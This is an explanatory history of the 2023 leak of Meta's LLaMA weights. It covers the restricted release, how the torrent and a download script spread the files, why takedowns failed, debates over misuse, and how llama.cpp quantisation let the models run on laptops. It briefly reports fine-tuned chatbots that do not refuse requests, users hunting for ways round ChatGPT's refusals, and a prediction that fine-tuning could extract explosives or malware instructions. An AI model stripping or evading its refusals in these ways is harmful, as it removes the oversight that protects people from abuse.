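# The 2023 LLaMA weight leak and its consequences

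## What LLaMA was and what could be downloaded before it

LLaMA (short for Large Language Model Meta AI) is a family of language models that Meta, the owner of Facebook, announced on 24 February 2023. Meta intended to give the models only to researchers whose applications it approved. About a week later someone posted a download link on the message board 4chan, after which anyone with enough disk space could download them. Over the following months programmers got LLaMA running on laptops, built cheap chatbots from it and made versions of those chatbots that did not refuse requests. By July 2023 Meta was offering the next version, Llama 2, to the public for free.

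The leak is a rare chance to see what happens when a capable model's weights become public. Judging how much harm it did requires knowing what was already available. If a spammer in February 2023 could already download a model as good as LLaMA, or get the same text from ChatGPT, the leak added little to what they could do.

### Weights, base models and fine-tuning

A language model continues text by computing a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one), picking a token, adding it to the text and repeating the process. The computation is a long series of multiplications and additions that uses learned numbers called weights, or parameters. These determine how the model processes information (Goldman, 2024, *How Mark Zuckerberg has fully rebuilt Meta around Llama*). During training, a computer runs the model over an enormous body of text and repeatedly adjusts each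 weight slightly so that the token that actually came next gets a higher probability. A "13B" model has 13 billion weights.

According to Meta's *LLaMA Model Card*, a data sheet for the models, the smallest LLaMA model passes text through 32 layers, each working on lists of 4,096 numbers. A layer of this design holds roughly 12 × 4,096² weights, or about 200 million, so 32 layers hold about 6.4 billion, nearly all of the weights in the "7B" model. At two bytes per weight, a common format at the time, the model takes up about 14 gigabytes, small enough to fit on a USB stick.

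A model fresh from this kind of training is a base model. It has learned only to continue text, so it may respond to a question with an answer or with more questions, since both are plausible continuations. To turn it into an assistant, developers fine-tune it, which means training it further on a much smaller set of examples, such as instructions paired with good replies. Refusals usually come from this stage too, when developers add examples or ratings that favour declining certain requests. Fine-tuning takes far less computation than the original training. The paper *BLOOM* (2022) describes a large multilingual model from an open research collaboration called BigScience. The team trained the base model on 366 billion tokens and fine-tuned it on 13 billion, and found that performance levelled off after 1 to 6 billion tokens of fine-tuning.

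Developers differ in how much access to their models they give outsiders. Stanford researchers who tested 30 models from 12 providers classed them as open, such as BLOOM; limited-access, meaning available through a company's service, such as OpenAI's GPT-3; or closed. A model is open-weight if its developer lets anyone download the weights, whatever the licence.

When a company offers a model as a service, every request passes through the company's machines, so it can log or refuse requests, close accounts, replace the model or shut the service down. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model privately without connecting to the developer, fine-tune it and pass it on, and the developer has no technical means of controlling that copy. A licence can forbid these uses, but it is only effective against people who can be found and who have something to lose in court.

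### LLaMA as Meta announced it

Meta's *Introducing LLaMA* (2023) describes four models, with 7, 13, 33 and 65 billion parameters. Meta trained the two larger ones on 1.4 trillion tokens and the 7B model on one trillion; the model card gives one trillion for the 13B model as well. All of the text came from public sources. Two collections of web pages supplied 82% of it, and the rest was computer code, Wikipedia, books, scientific papers, and questions and answers from the Stack Exchange sites. The use of public data mattered later because another group could in principle assemble a similar dataset without Meta's help.

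The result that drew attention was that the 13B model outperformed GPT-3 on most benchmarks, as reported in the LLaMA paper's abstract, which Willison (2023) reproduces in *Large language models are having their Stable Diffusion moment*. GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters, more than thirteen times as many, and nobody outside OpenAI and its partners could have a copy. According to the abstract, the 65B model was level with the best models of the time, Google's PaLM-540B and DeepMind's Chinchilla-70B.

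Small language models can outperform larger ones mostly by training on more text. *BloombergGPT* (2023), a paper on a language model for finance, reports that GPT-3 and Meta's own OPT were each trained on 300 billion tokens, BLOOM on 366 billion and GPT-NeoX on 472 billion. LLaMA's smallest model was trained on more than twice as many tokens as any of them. Multiplying parameters by tokens gives a rough measure of training computation. On that measure, LLaMA-13B took about a quarter as much as GPT-3, and LLaMA-65B took about 1.7 times as much. A smaller model also needs less computing power each time it runs, which benefits whoever ends up with the file.

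LLaMA was a base model. Meta warned that it had not trained the models with human feedback, which companies use to make models helpful and to make them refuse some requests, so they could produce toxic or offensive content, false information or unhelpful answers. It told users not to build applications on them without first assessing the risks. The leaked models had no trained refusals to remove, and they had not been trained to follow instructions, which made them awkward for casual users, well-meaning or malicious.

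### What anyone could already download

Language models were publicly available before LLaMA. In April 2022, *GPT-NeoX-20B* (Black, Biderman and colleagues, 2022) listed the freely available ones larger than GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model. The list included GPT-J, with 6 billion parameters, several Meta models called FairSeq, with up to 13 billion, and an 11-billion-parameter model whose published code did not work. The paper also introduced GPT-NeoX, a model from the volunteer research group EleutherAI that was larger than any on the list, with 20 billion parameters.

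Two much larger releases followed within the year. *OPT* (Zhang, Roller and colleagues, 2022) announced a series of Meta models that imitated GPT-3. Meta let anyone download the sizes up to 66 billion parameters but reserved the 175-billion-parameter model for applicants. BigScience let anyone download even the largest version of BLOOM for free, under a licence with 13 restrictions on use. That version has 176 billion parameters, about as many as GPT-3. BigScience also released BLOOMZ, a version of BLOOM fine-tuned on a wide mix of tasks. In February 2023, anyone could download an open-weight model the same day, including one with some training in following instructions.

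But these models were weaker than LLaMA, needed far more hardware, or both. Black and colleagues published scores for GPT-J and GPT-NeoX-20B on several tests that also appear in Meta's model card. In WinoGrande, the model must work out which noun a pronoun refers to. PIQA tests everyday physical common sense, and ARC Challenge consists of difficult school science questions. The scores below are percentages of correct answers, and memory is calculated at two bytes per weight.

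| Model | Open to | Memory for the weights | WinoGrande | PIQA | ARC Challenge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J (6B) | anyone | 12 GB | 66.0 | 75.6 | 36.0 |
| GPT-NeoX-20B | anyone | 40 GB | 68.3 | 77.4 | 41.0 |
| LLaMA-7B | approved researchers | 14 GB | 70.1 | 79.8 | 47.6 |
| LLaMA-13B | approved researchers | 26 GB | 73.0 | 80.1 | 52.7 |
| LLaMA-33B | approved researchers | 66 GB | 76.0 | 82.3 | 57.8 |
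| LLaMA-65B | approved researchers | 130 GB | 77.0 | 82.8 | 56.0 |

The smallest LLaMA model scores higher than GPT-NeoX-20B on all three tests and uses about a third of the memory. The gaps are approximate, because Black and colleagues put five worked examples in front of each question, and different teams' test programs can score the same model differently. Hugging Face's *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* describes this second problem with LLaMA on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in dozens of school and professional subjects, where one widely used test program gave results significantly different from those Meta's researchers had reported. Differences in testing could account for the smallest model's two-point lead on PIQA, but its lead of nearly seven points on ARC Challenge, and the 13B model's lead of almost twelve, are harder to explain that way.

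GPT-NeoX's results against GPT-3 were mixed. Without worked examples, it scored 32% in marketing and 28% in management on MMLU, where guessing gets 25%. The largest GPT-3 model scored 49% and 46%. Black and colleagues reported that GPT-NeoX did better than GPT-3 when given five examples per question, but they took GPT-3's scores from an earlier paper because they could not afford to run that test on it.

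The comparison is less direct for OPT and BLOOM. Zhang and colleagues found that the OPT models' average scores followed the trend of GPT-3 models as size increased when the models were given no worked examples, but lagged somewhat when they were given some. That would put OPT-66B, the largest OPT model that anyone could download, somewhat below the full GPT-3, and so probably below LLaMA-13B, which is a fifth the size of OPT-66B. In its makers' tests on SuperGLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks, BLOOM did well above chance on two tasks, as did OPT and GPT-J, but much less convincingly on the others. BLOOM was also trained on many languages, as the project intended, which did not help its English. LLaMA's developers judged in their paper that none of OPT, GPT-NeoX and BLOOM could compete with the best private models.

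Hardware also limited who could run these models. For GPT-NeoX-20B, Black and colleagues recommended two RTX 3090 Ti cards, the top of Nvidia's gaming range, or a single A6000 workstation card, and wrote that wide access to models would also require wide access to computers. OPT-66B needs about 132 gigabytes for its weights alone. BLOOM needs about 350 gigabytes, and its public version ran on a rented machine with 16 graphics processors. Willison, a programmer who had followed these releases closely, wrote that a GPT-3-class model needed several data-centre processors costing $8,000 or more each. By his account, dozens of open models had come out, but none was at once easy to run at home, good enough to be useful and open enough to tinker with.

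LLaMA-13B could run on a single data-centre processor as Meta supplied it, and the 7B model fitted on one good gaming graphics card. Storing each weight in fewer bits soon made both small enough to run on a laptop. LLaMA therefore offered better quality per gigabyte than the models the public could already download. This was a large gain for hobbyists, but a smaller one for a criminal group or government agency that could rent a server and run BLOOM. Benchmarks of science questions and pronouns are also a poor guide to how well a model writes spam, and GPT-J may already have been good enough for some of that work.

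### What ChatGPT already offered

The baseline also includes a service, ChatGPT, which OpenAI launched on 30 November 2022. It was free to use and had an estimated 100 million monthly users within two months, according to VentureBeat. Unlike LLaMA, it followed instructions out of the box, so a person who wanted a persuasive email in good English only had to ask for one.

Willison listed the misuses that seemed most likely once people could run such models themselves: spam, automated romance scams, trolling and hate speech, fake news, and automated radicalisation. Nearly all of these consist of ordinary text written for a bad purpose. A model can refuse a request when the bad purpose is explicit, but a scammer's first message to a lonely stranger reads like anyone else's. From the first week, users were also looking for ways round the refusals. On 4 December 2022, Willison published a blog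 post titled "A new AI game: Give me ideas for crimes to do".

In February 2023, anyone who wanted to misuse a language model could already use ChatGPT, which was free and wrote better than LLaMA. But OpenAI could see users' conversations, ban their accounts, limit their requests and tighten ChatGPT's refusals as the company learned. Willison called this "a thin layer of defence" and thought it was gone once the models ran on private machines. It is uncertain how much misuse these controls had been preventing. They would have mattered most to someone who wanted a very large volume of text, content that ChatGPT reliably refused to produce, or a model fine-tuned for one kind of abuse.

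### Why Meta restricted access

Meta said in its announcement that "to maintain integrity and prevent misuse", it would license the models for noncommercial research only and decide on access case by case. Applicants could come from universities, government, civil society or industrial laboratories. Fortune (2023) reported the same day that Meta was also trying to create a buzz for its own technology while the field was focused on Google and Microsoft.

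Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, was blunter when someone asked why researchers had to fill in a form. He replied that the last time Meta had made a language model available to everyone, "people threw vitriol at our face" and said it would destroy the fabric of society.

That model was Galactica, which Meta had trained on scientific text, including 48 million papers, and released as a public demo in November 2022. Goldman recounts that users soon got it to cite papers that did not exist and to write about the benefits of eating crushed glass. Meta took the demo down on 17 November, after three days. In a comment that Willison (2023) reposted, Ross Taylor, a member of the eight-person team, later admitted that they had released a "demo of a base model without checks" and had trusted that four disclaimers about false output would be enough. Joelle Pineau, Meta's vice president of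 AI research, told VentureBeat that the company had misjudged people's expectations and that the lessons went into the next generation of models.

Galactica cannot fully explain why Meta restricted access to LLaMA, because Meta had restricted a model in the same way before. In May 2022, six months before the Galactica demo, Zhang and colleagues offered OPT-175B on request to groups described in almost the same words. But Meta had let anyone download the OPT models of up to 66 billion parameters, whereas it restricted even the 7B version of LLaMA. The backlash against Galactica may well account for that change, and so may resistance inside the company. The New York Times (2023), citing five people familiar with the discussion, reported that Meta's legal and policy teams pushed back when LeCun's researchers asked to release their new model openly, and reminded Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive,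 of the uproar over hate speech and misinformation on Facebook.

Black and colleagues argued in 2022 that keeping weights private was not enough to prevent misuse, because the companies and governments that can afford to train large models are far more likely to do large-scale harm with them than a random individual is. That may be right about large-scale harm, but it has little bearing on fraud and harassment, which individuals commit every day. Meta's access restrictions also had a more practical weakness, since every approved applicant received the actual files and any one applicant could share them.

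## The leak and the attempt to contain it, March 2023

A researcher who wanted LLaMA filled in a Google form. If Meta approved the request, it emailed the applicant a signed web address, which contained a code proving permission to download. The applicant pasted the address into a short script, which copied the weights to the applicant's own disk. Meta gave these instructions in *LLaMA*, its project page on GitHub, a site where programmers publish code.

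Accounts differ on how strict the vetting was. According to a New York Times article reprinted in the NZ Herald, academics, government researchers and others gave Meta an email address, and the company vetted applicants before they could download the files. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, wrote in his newsletter *Import AI 319* (2023) that the weights had gone to "seemingly anyone with a .edu address". The New York Times later put the number of outside researchers at 4,000 and requests at more than 100,000. It did not date either figure, so it is not known how many people had the files on the day they leaked.

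### The first weekend

Analytics India Magazine's *Meta's LLaMA Leaked to the Public, Thanks To 4chan* gives the most precise account of the leak. A user called "llamanon" posted a torrent link on 4chan's technology board at about 9:45 pm Indian time on Thursday 2 March, in a thread where people tried out chatbots for role-play. The Verge's *Meta's powerful AI language model has leaked online* dates the post to 3 March, and CyberScoop's *Powerful Meta large language model widely available online* also gives Friday. Time zones do not explain the difference, because 9:45 pm on Thursday in India is Thursday morning in the United States. The American outlets may have dated the link's spread beyond 4chan instead. On either date, the files were public within a week of Meta's announcement.

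A torrent link holds a fingerprint of the files, not the files themselves. A program uses the fingerprint to find other people who have the files, and each downloader's computer passes pieces on to other downloaders. The torrent that people downloaded that weekend held all four model sizes, about 235 gigabytes in total, though Analytics India Magazine mentions only the 7B and 65B models.

Someone then submitted a pull request to Meta's GitHub page. Anyone can submit a pull request, which proposes a change to a project's files that the owner can accept or ignore. This one was titled "save bandwidth by using a torrent to distribute more efficiently", and according to 80 Level's *Meta's AI Language Model LLaMA Gets Leaked*, it would have replaced the Google form with the torrent. Another pull request offered a torrent of an alternate set of weights, and on 4 March another listed copies on Hugging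 Face, the main site for sharing models.

The files were genuine. Matthew Di Ferrante, a machine learning engineer, told The Verge that he had compared the leaked version with the one Meta distributed and that they matched.

Shawn Presser, an independent researcher who posts code as shawwn, made the files much easier to get. In an interview that he published in full, Presser recalled starting the torrent, seeing that it would take more than 16 hours and looking through the files that had already arrived. One of them contained the download link Meta had issued to the original recipient, which still worked and fetched the models straight from Meta's servers. Presser posted a script on GitHub that used the link and announced it on Twitter.

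Meta shut the link off about two hours later. On an early version of the page for his *llama-dl* script, Presser noted the closure at 2:43 am US Central time and announced a replacement at 3:58 am. In those 75 minutes he had copied everything to Cloudflare, a hosting company that did not charge for outgoing data. Transfer fees for files this large would normally have run to thousands of dollars if many people downloaded them. By the timings on Presser's page, all four models took 19 minutes to download from Meta's servers, 98 minutes from the copy and around six hours by torrent, so closing the link added a little over an hour for people who used the copy. Presser's announcement had more than 140,000 views by 6 March, and he assumed that thousands of people had used the script, though he had no count.

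### Who leaked it

Nobody has publicly identified llamanon. The torrent contained the leaker's link, apparently by accident, and Presser expected Meta to find its owner by searching a list of the links it had sent out. Analytics India Magazine also reported that the leaker had left a unique identifier in the files. Presser doubted that a Meta employee was responsible, since the link looked like one sent to an approved applicant. However, the person who received the link may not be the person who posted it. Meta refused to answer The Verge's questions about where the leak came from, and it is not publicly known whether the company traced the link or took action against its owner.

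The identifier was also a weak deterrent. It was in the download link, and the weights probably carried no mark of who had received them, since Di Ferrante found that the leaked copy matched the official one. A more careful leaker could have deleted one small file and posted the rest without leaving Meta anything to trace.

### Meta's response

On Monday 6 March, Meta asked Hugging Face to remove the copies listed in the pull request, and Hugging Face complied. Its chief executive, Clément Delangue, shared the wording of a takedown notice and warned users not to upload the weights, as Vice reported in *Facebook's Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online*. The notice called the upload an unauthorised distribution of Meta's property.

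Meta defended its approach the same day. It told reporters that "some have tried to circumvent the approval process", and added, "we believe the current release strategy allows us to balance responsibility and openness". Nellis reported in *Meta will keep releasing AI tools despite leak claims* (Reuters) that the company would keep giving its models to approved researchers. Vice noted that Meta did not deny the leak. In June, two senators sent the company a letter asking how it had assessed the risk of releasing LLaMA (U.S. Senate, 2023).

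Meta took two more weeks to act against Presser's script. On 20 March, Meta (2023) sent GitHub a notice through a contractor, saying that the page and most of the copies other users had made of it infringed its copyright. GitHub took down the page and all the copies the next day, 403 repositories in total. The notice relied on the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, a US law that shields a website from liability for its users' uploads if it removes material promptly after a copyright owner complains. GitHub did not have to decide whether copyright covers model weights, which was unsettled because a training process, rather than a person, produces them.

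### Why the takedowns did not work

GitHub and Hugging Face, which are companies with legal departments, complied with takedown notices within a day or so. A torrent has no central host that can receive a notice and remove the files. The people sharing them are mostly anonymous and spread across many countries, each with a copy on their own computer, and removing one person leaves the others able to supply every piece. Presser's shortcut also strengthened the torrent. When he pointed a torrent program at the files he had downloaded from Meta's server, the program began sharing them at once because they matched the torrent's fingerprint exactly.

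The files were also small enough to spread easily. The full set of models totaled 235 gigabytes, which fit on a cheap external drive and could be downloaded overnight on a good home connection.

New versions also appeared faster than Meta sent notices. Programmers converted the weights to other formats and compressed them, and each new version got its own torrent. *Meta's LLaMA 4-bit chatbot guide for language model hackers and engineer* (cedrickchee, 2023) listed new torrents on 9 and 11 March, before Meta had complained about Presser's script. On Hugging Face, Neko-Institute-of-Science's *LLaMA-7B-HF* page offered a converted copy of the 7B model and a torrent of the full set labelled 4 April, a month after Meta's first requests to that site. Presser's page also survived the takedown because someone had archived it outside GitHub.

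The notices could still affect people with something to lose. Presser thought Meta would not risk its reputation by pursuing hobbyists, but warned readers that anyone who built a paid service on the weights should expect to hear from Meta's lawyers. Meserole, then head of an AI policy programme at the Brookings Institution, told CyberScoop that this left LLaMA "in the worst place of all": still relatively closed to the general public but "accessible to every malicious actor that seeks it out".

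### One leaker or many possible leakers

If llamanon had not posted the link to the weights, someone else might well have posted one soon afterwards. In that case, llamanon's decision affected little except the date of the leak.

The chance of a leak rises with the number of people holding the files. If each of N recipients independently has the same small chance p of posting them over some period, the chance that nobody does is (1 − p)^N. Nobody has measured p, but taking 1 in 1,000 as an illustration, the chance of a leak among 4,000 recipients is about 98%, and removing any one recipient barely changes it. To keep that chance down to 10%, Meta would have had to stop at about 105 people.

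The first leak came after about a week, which is weak evidence about the actual rate. If leaks arrive at random at a constant rate, the average wait for a second leaker would equal the average wait for the first, and a single observation of seven days is compatible (at the usual 95% level) with an average anywhere from two days to nine months. If the average were close to nine months, a second leak would probably have come after Meta released Llama 2 to the public, which it did less than twenty weeks after the first leak.

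Other evidence favours a short delay. Clark wrote at the end of February that he would bet $100 on the weights reaching a torrent service within six months, and when they did within days, he called it "inevitable". Many people had applied for access, so the number of recipients was probably still growing. Approval also did not keep out people with ties to 4chan. According to *Runaway LLaMA*, an article from the newsletter The Batch, Alfredo Ortega, a software engineer and 4chan user, built a LLaMA chatbot that users prompted to produce hate speech, and said he had downloaded his copy legitimately.

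The best evidence that restricted release could prevent a leak is OPT-175B, which Meta had offered to approved researchers on similar terms since May 2022. Vice described LLaMA as the first proprietary model from a major technology company to leak. If that is right, OPT-175B had gone ten months without leaking. But it was a weaker model and needed about 350 gigabytes of memory, so few people could have used a leaked copy or would have looked for one. LLaMA's smaller sizes ran on hardware that hobbyists owned or could rent. Giving the files to many people made a leak possible, and demand for LLaMA probably made it happen quickly.

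The assumption of equal and independent chances is also doubtful. Most academics may have had no inclination to post the files, in which case nearly all the risk came from a few people, and removing one of them would have noticeably lowered the chance of a leak. Even so, with thousands of approved recipients, llamanon was probably not the only one willing to post the files. Without llamanon, a delay of days or weeks seems more likely than one of many months, which makes Meta's decision to distribute the files this way a more important cause of the leak than llamanon's decision to share them.

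Meta could have given out far fewer copies, or marked each one so that it could be traced. It could also have kept the weights on its own machines and let researchers send requests to them. That would have prevented this kind of leak, but much of the research Meta wanted to support requires the weights themselves. Meta had said in its announcement that limited access was holding back research into how such models work and how to make them less biased and toxic.

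### What people predicted

The leak prompted forecasts that later evidence can help test. Jeffrey Ladish, a cybersecurity researcher, tweeted, "Get ready for loads of personalized spam and phishing attempts". An increase in such messages would count against the leak only if some of it came from LLaMA or its derivatives, since ChatGPT could write the same emails. CyberScoop made a more serious prediction, that getting instructions for explosives or malware out of the model would only require fine-tuning it. Meserole's remark was about access, so it can be true even if no malicious actor ever used the model.

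Clark worried less about LLaMA than about what would follow it. He saw a "race to the bottom" in which companies moved from tightly controlling their models to spreading them as widely as possible, with Meta using openness to stand out from its rivals. He argued that the more models were in circulation, the greater the chance that someone would discover a dangerous ability in one of them. He expected a fully open-source language model next. In the following issue, *Import AI 320*, he called the episode a "lab leak" and an "uncontrolled experiment", and guessed that someone would use the weights to imitate ChatGPT within a couple of months. Clark's company sold access to models whose weights it kept private, so it had a commercial interest in the question, but his predictions can still be checked.

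Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton, made the opposite case in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *The LLaMA is out of the bag*. They wrote that models only slightly less capable, such as GPT-J, had been public for years, and that they knew of no documented case of malicious use apart from one research study. They did not think underreporting explained this, because the press had found plenty of misuse that was not meant to hurt anyone, such as students cheating and websites publishing machine-written articles. They also doubted that the cost of writing limited scammers. A spammer's main difficulty is finding the few people who will fall for the scam, and a cruder message can help by putting everyone else off. They thought personalised conversation was a bigger danger than cheap text. If reports of malicious use were still conspicuously absent after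 a few months, they wrote, people should lower their estimates of the risk.

Presser made a similar comparison with GPT-2. People had called its largest version dangerous in 2019, but four years later he could see no widespread harm from it. He conceded that a model connected to a phone line could try to cheat grandmothers out of their savings all day. His claim that the benefits would outweigh the harms by at least ten to one is hard to test, unlike his forecast that people would have something as polished as ChatGPT on their own computers within a year or two.

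Supporters of open access also expected the leak to make AI safer. According to The Verge's summary of their view, developers can find a model's weaknesses and build safeguards only if many people test it. However, approved researchers already had LLaMA, so the leak enabled only the work of people whom Meta had turned down or who had never applied. *Runaway LLaMA* suggested that this group might contribute less than its size implied, since conscientious researchers would respect Meta's terms while bad actors ignored them.

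Stella Biderman, the director of EleutherAI, expected the leak to damage trust between companies and academics and make it harder for anyone to release models. She also told The Verge that computing power would be the "number one constraint" on using LLaMA effectively, because most people did not own hardware that could run the largest version.

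## Running the models on home computers, from March 2023

The constraint on computing power that Biderman described loosened within a week. On the evening of Friday 10 March 2023, Georgi Gerganov, a programmer in Sofia, published llama.cpp, a program that ran LLaMA-7B on a MacBook. "This was hacked in an evening", Gerganov (2023) wrote in the project's instructions, *llama.cpp*, adding that he had no idea if it worked correctly. Meta's own code required Nvidia hardware, as Willison recalls in *9 posts tagged “georgi-gerganov”*, but Gerganov's program used the central processor, which every computer has.

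As a test, Gerganov had the model continue the sentence "Building a website can be done in 10 simple steps:". It produced ten plausible steps, such as choosing a domain name and writing product descriptions, at about 16 tokens per second. Then it went off topic, explaining what a website is, and began to repeat itself, as base models often do. At the time, only the 7B model worked, and only on Apple's own chips.

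Willison got the 7B model running that night on a MacBook Pro with 64 GB of memory, and the 13B model the next morning. He had expected to wait a few more years before he could run a GPT-3-class model on his own computer. On 12 March, Artem Andreenko ran LLaMA-7B on a Raspberry Pi, a small, cheap computer for hobbyists, at about 10 seconds per token. The following day, Anish Thite had it working on a Pixel 6 phone at 26 seconds per token. At those speeds, a 100-token paragraph takes 17 minutes on the Raspberry Pi and 43 minutes on the phone, which is too slow for practical use, but the laptop versions were fast enough. People soon had LLaMA running on Windows too, according to an Ars Technica report quoted in Slashdot's *You Can Now Run a GPT-3 Level AI Model On Your Laptop*.

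### Fitting the model into memory

Meta's files stored each weight in 16 bits, so LLaMA-7B took up 13.5 GB. Many laptops in 2023 had 8 or 16 GB of memory, and the operating system and other programs needed part of that.

Quantisation means storing each weight in fewer bits. Four bits can distinguish only 16 values, which is too few if the same 16 have to serve the whole model, because some weights are many times larger than others. llama.cpp therefore quantises the weights in small blocks:

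1. The program splits the weights into blocks of 32.
2. In each block it finds the weight furthest from zero and divides its size by 7. The result is the block's scale.
3. It divides every weight in the block by the scale and rounds to the nearest whole number. The answer lies between −7 and 7, so it fits in 4 bits.
4. It saves the whole numbers and the scale, and discards the original weights.

To run the model, the program multiplies each whole number by its block's scale. Suppose a block of 32 weights includes 0.70, 0.33, −0.12 and 0.04, and 0.70 is the largest. The scale is 0.10, so the program saves these four weights as 7, 3, −1 and 0 and later reads them back as 0.70, 0.30, −0.10 and 0. No weight changes by more than half the scale. A single very large weight increases the scale and the rounding errors of the other 31 weights. Smaller blocks limit this effect but require the program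 to store more scales.

In the first version, each 32-bit scale was shared among 32 weights, which added one bit per weight and raised the total from 4 bits to 5. This matches the size of Gerganov's first file, which was 4.2 GB for 6.7 billion weights. The project later cut the scale to 16 bits, which reduced the total to 4.5 bits per weight. The memory needed, in gigabytes, is the number of weights in billions times the bits per weight, divided by 8.

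| Model | Weights | At 16 bits | At 5 bits (March 2023) | At 4.5 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 6.7 billion | 13.5 GB | 4.2 GB | 3.8 GB |
| LLaMA-65B | 65.2 billion | 130 GB | 41 GB | 37 GB |

The program also needs memory for the text it is working on. In Gerganov's test it set aside 512 MB for up to 512 tokens. Even so, the 7B model fitted on a laptop with 8 GB, and a MacBook with 64 GB could hold the 65B model, which at 16 bits had needed more than one data-centre processor.

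When Gerganov published the program, he did not know how much the rounding worsened the model's output. Within weeks the project had measured the effect using perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts a text, where lower is better. A perplexity of 6 means that the model is on average as unsure of the next token as if it were choosing among six equally likely ones. *Inference of LLaMA model in pure C/C++*, llama.cpp's instructions as of spring 2023, reports that LLaMA-7B scored 5.96 on a set of Wikipedia articles at 16 bits and 6.59 at 4 bits, about 11% worse. A variant that saved a second number for each block, so that it could shift the range of values as well as stretch it, scored 6.30 but made a larger file.

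The 13B model at 4 bits had a perplexity of 5.60, better than the 7B model at 16 bits, and by the project's figures it needed 7.8 GB of memory rather than 13 GB. People with a fixed amount of memory were therefore better off running a bigger model at 4 bits than a smaller one at 16 bits. It is less clear how much an 11% rise in perplexity worsens an answer, and predicting Wikipedia text is a poor test of arithmetic or code, where one wrong token can spoil the result.

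### What limits the speed

To produce one token, the processor has to read every weight from memory. It does little with each one, a multiplication and an addition, and usually finishes before the memory can deliver more. When a model is writing for one person, memory bandwidth, the amount of data that the memory can deliver per second, sets an upper limit:

tokens per second ≤ bandwidth ÷ bytes read per token

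MacBooks with Apple's M2 Pro chip, which went on sale in early 2023, have a bandwidth of 200 GB per second, as did those with the older M1 Pro. This limits LLaMA-7B to 200 ÷ 4.2, or about 48 tokens per second, at 5 bits and 200 ÷ 13.5, or about 15, at 16 bits. If Gerganov ran his test on the M1 Pro laptop that appears in another of his demonstrations, his 16 tokens per second was about a third of the 4-bit limit. That gap is unsurprising for software written in an evening, and the quantised model was already slightly faster than the 16-bit model could have been on that machine.

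LLaMA-65B at 5 bits could generate at most 5 tokens per second at the same bandwidth, roughly as fast as people read. A typical Windows laptop of the time had about 50 GB per second of bandwidth, enough for 12 tokens per second with the 7B model and barely one with the 65B model. Gaming cards are much faster. The RTX 3090 Ti reads about 1,000 GB per second, but it has only 24 GB of memory, so the 65B model does not fit even at 4 bits. Apple's computers attracted people who wanted to run large models because the graphics processor can use main memory, and buyers could order a lot of it.

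The Raspberry Pi was very slow, probably because it had to keep fetching weights from storage, which is many times slower than memory. It had 4 GB of memory, and the model needed about 4.5 GB, including its workspace.

A hosted service with many customers can read each weight once and use it for dozens of requests at the same time. It therefore gets far more text out of the same hardware than someone at home having one conversation, and better home computers do not remove this cost advantage.

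### From source code to an app

In March 2023, a llama.cpp user had to download the source code, compile it, find the weights, convert them, quantise them and type a command. The project banned links to the weights, even in discussions, and referred people to Meta's application form. It also asked users to check their files against a list of fingerprints before reporting a problem. This check worked equally well for files from Meta and files from a torrent. Gerganov was asked about Meta's terms on the podcast Changelog a few days after he published the program. He said that he had "submitted a form" and was not distributing the model, so he thought he was fine.

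Other programmers quickly added missing features, and by spring llama.cpp handled all four LLaMA sizes and ran on Windows, Linux and Android phones. Rickard lists other early tools, including dalai, which simplified installation, and GPTQ-for-LLaMA, which quantised the models by a different method. Two later programs, Ollama and LM Studio, let people run models locally without compiling anything. Ollama downloads and starts a model with one typed command, and it made uncensored models easy to get. LM Studio is a desktop application with a catalogue of models and a chat window. Both originally used llama.cpp for the computation. llama.cpp can also run as a server that takes requests from other programs, and some people have left such servers open to the internet, where strangers could read the prompts.

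In spring 2023, llama.cpp users had to convert the popular model GPT4All because it came in a format that the project had just abandoned. In August 2023, the project introduced GGUF, a format that stores a model's weights in the same file as the other information needed to run it, such as its vocabulary and layer sizes. Developers can add new kinds of information to the format without making older files unusable.

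Meta now publishes GGUF files itself. *Muse Glimmer 30B GGUF* (2026) offers quantised versions of a 30-billion-parameter model that Meta designed to carry out tasks on consumer hardware, with instructions for running them in llama.cpp. Another page, also titled *Muse Glimmer 30B GGUF*, recommends a 4-bit version of 17.3 GB, or 4.6 bits per weight. The smallest version in LM Studio's *Muse Glimmer* listing needs 26 GB of memory. A computer that could run LLaMA-33B at 4 bits in 2023, which took about 20 GB, has roughly enough memory for the 17.3 GB version. Users with less memory can choose a coarser version, since llama.cpp has added formats from 8 bits down to 1.5.

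In the 2023 interview, Gerganov called llama.cpp a hobby, made no promises about it and hoped that other people would take over much of the work. He later founded a company, ggml.ai, named after ggml, the library of mathematical routines that llama.cpp uses. In February 2026 the company joined Hugging Face, which had removed copies of LLaMA from its site at Meta's request three years earlier. They plan to make new models work in llama.cpp with a single click and to make the software easier for casual users. Willison notes that Ollama and LM Studio had done most of the work of making it easier.

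Usage is hard to measure because a program that runs offline sends no usage data. A project listing titled *llama.cpp* showed 94,900 GitHub stars on 12 February 2026. Stars are bookmarks, and many people who use llama.cpp through another application have probably never seen its GitHub page.

Gerganov's use of these models gives some idea of their quality. In 2023 he told Changelog that he found speech recognition much more useful than text generation. In June 2026 he wrote that he had used Qwen3.6-27B almost daily for a month and a half for small programming tasks. That model is small enough to run on a good gaming graphics card. But in March 2026 he had warned that running such models as coding agents depended on a fragile chain of software from different developers, and that what users saw was very probably "still broken in some subtle way".

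### Muse Spark Open on two desktop machines

On 15 October 2026 Meta, which had resumed releasing its larger models, published the weights of Muse Spark Open. The model has 816 billion parameters, more than twelve times as many as the largest LLaMA. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) lists llama.cpp among the programs that can run it. Meta demonstrated the model on two Mac Studios, Apple's small desktop computers, each with 512 GB of memory.

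The model uses only 42 billion of its parameters for each token. Fernandez (2026), in *Muse Spark Open*, explains that its layers contain 256 groups of weights, called experts, of which the model selects 8 for each token. All 256 have to be in memory, since the next token may need different ones, but the processor reads only those selected. The total number of parameters therefore determines how much memory the model needs, and the active number largely determines its speed.

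The table shows which precisions fit. It allows half a bit per weight for the scales, except at 4 bits, where the 493 GB figure comes from Voorhees (2026), *Meta Releases Muse Spark Open, an Over 800 Billion Parameter Model*.

| Precision | Bits per weight | Memory for the weights | One 512 GB machine | Two 512 GB machines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 16 | 1,632 GB | no | no |
| 8-bit | 8.5 | 867 GB | no | yes |
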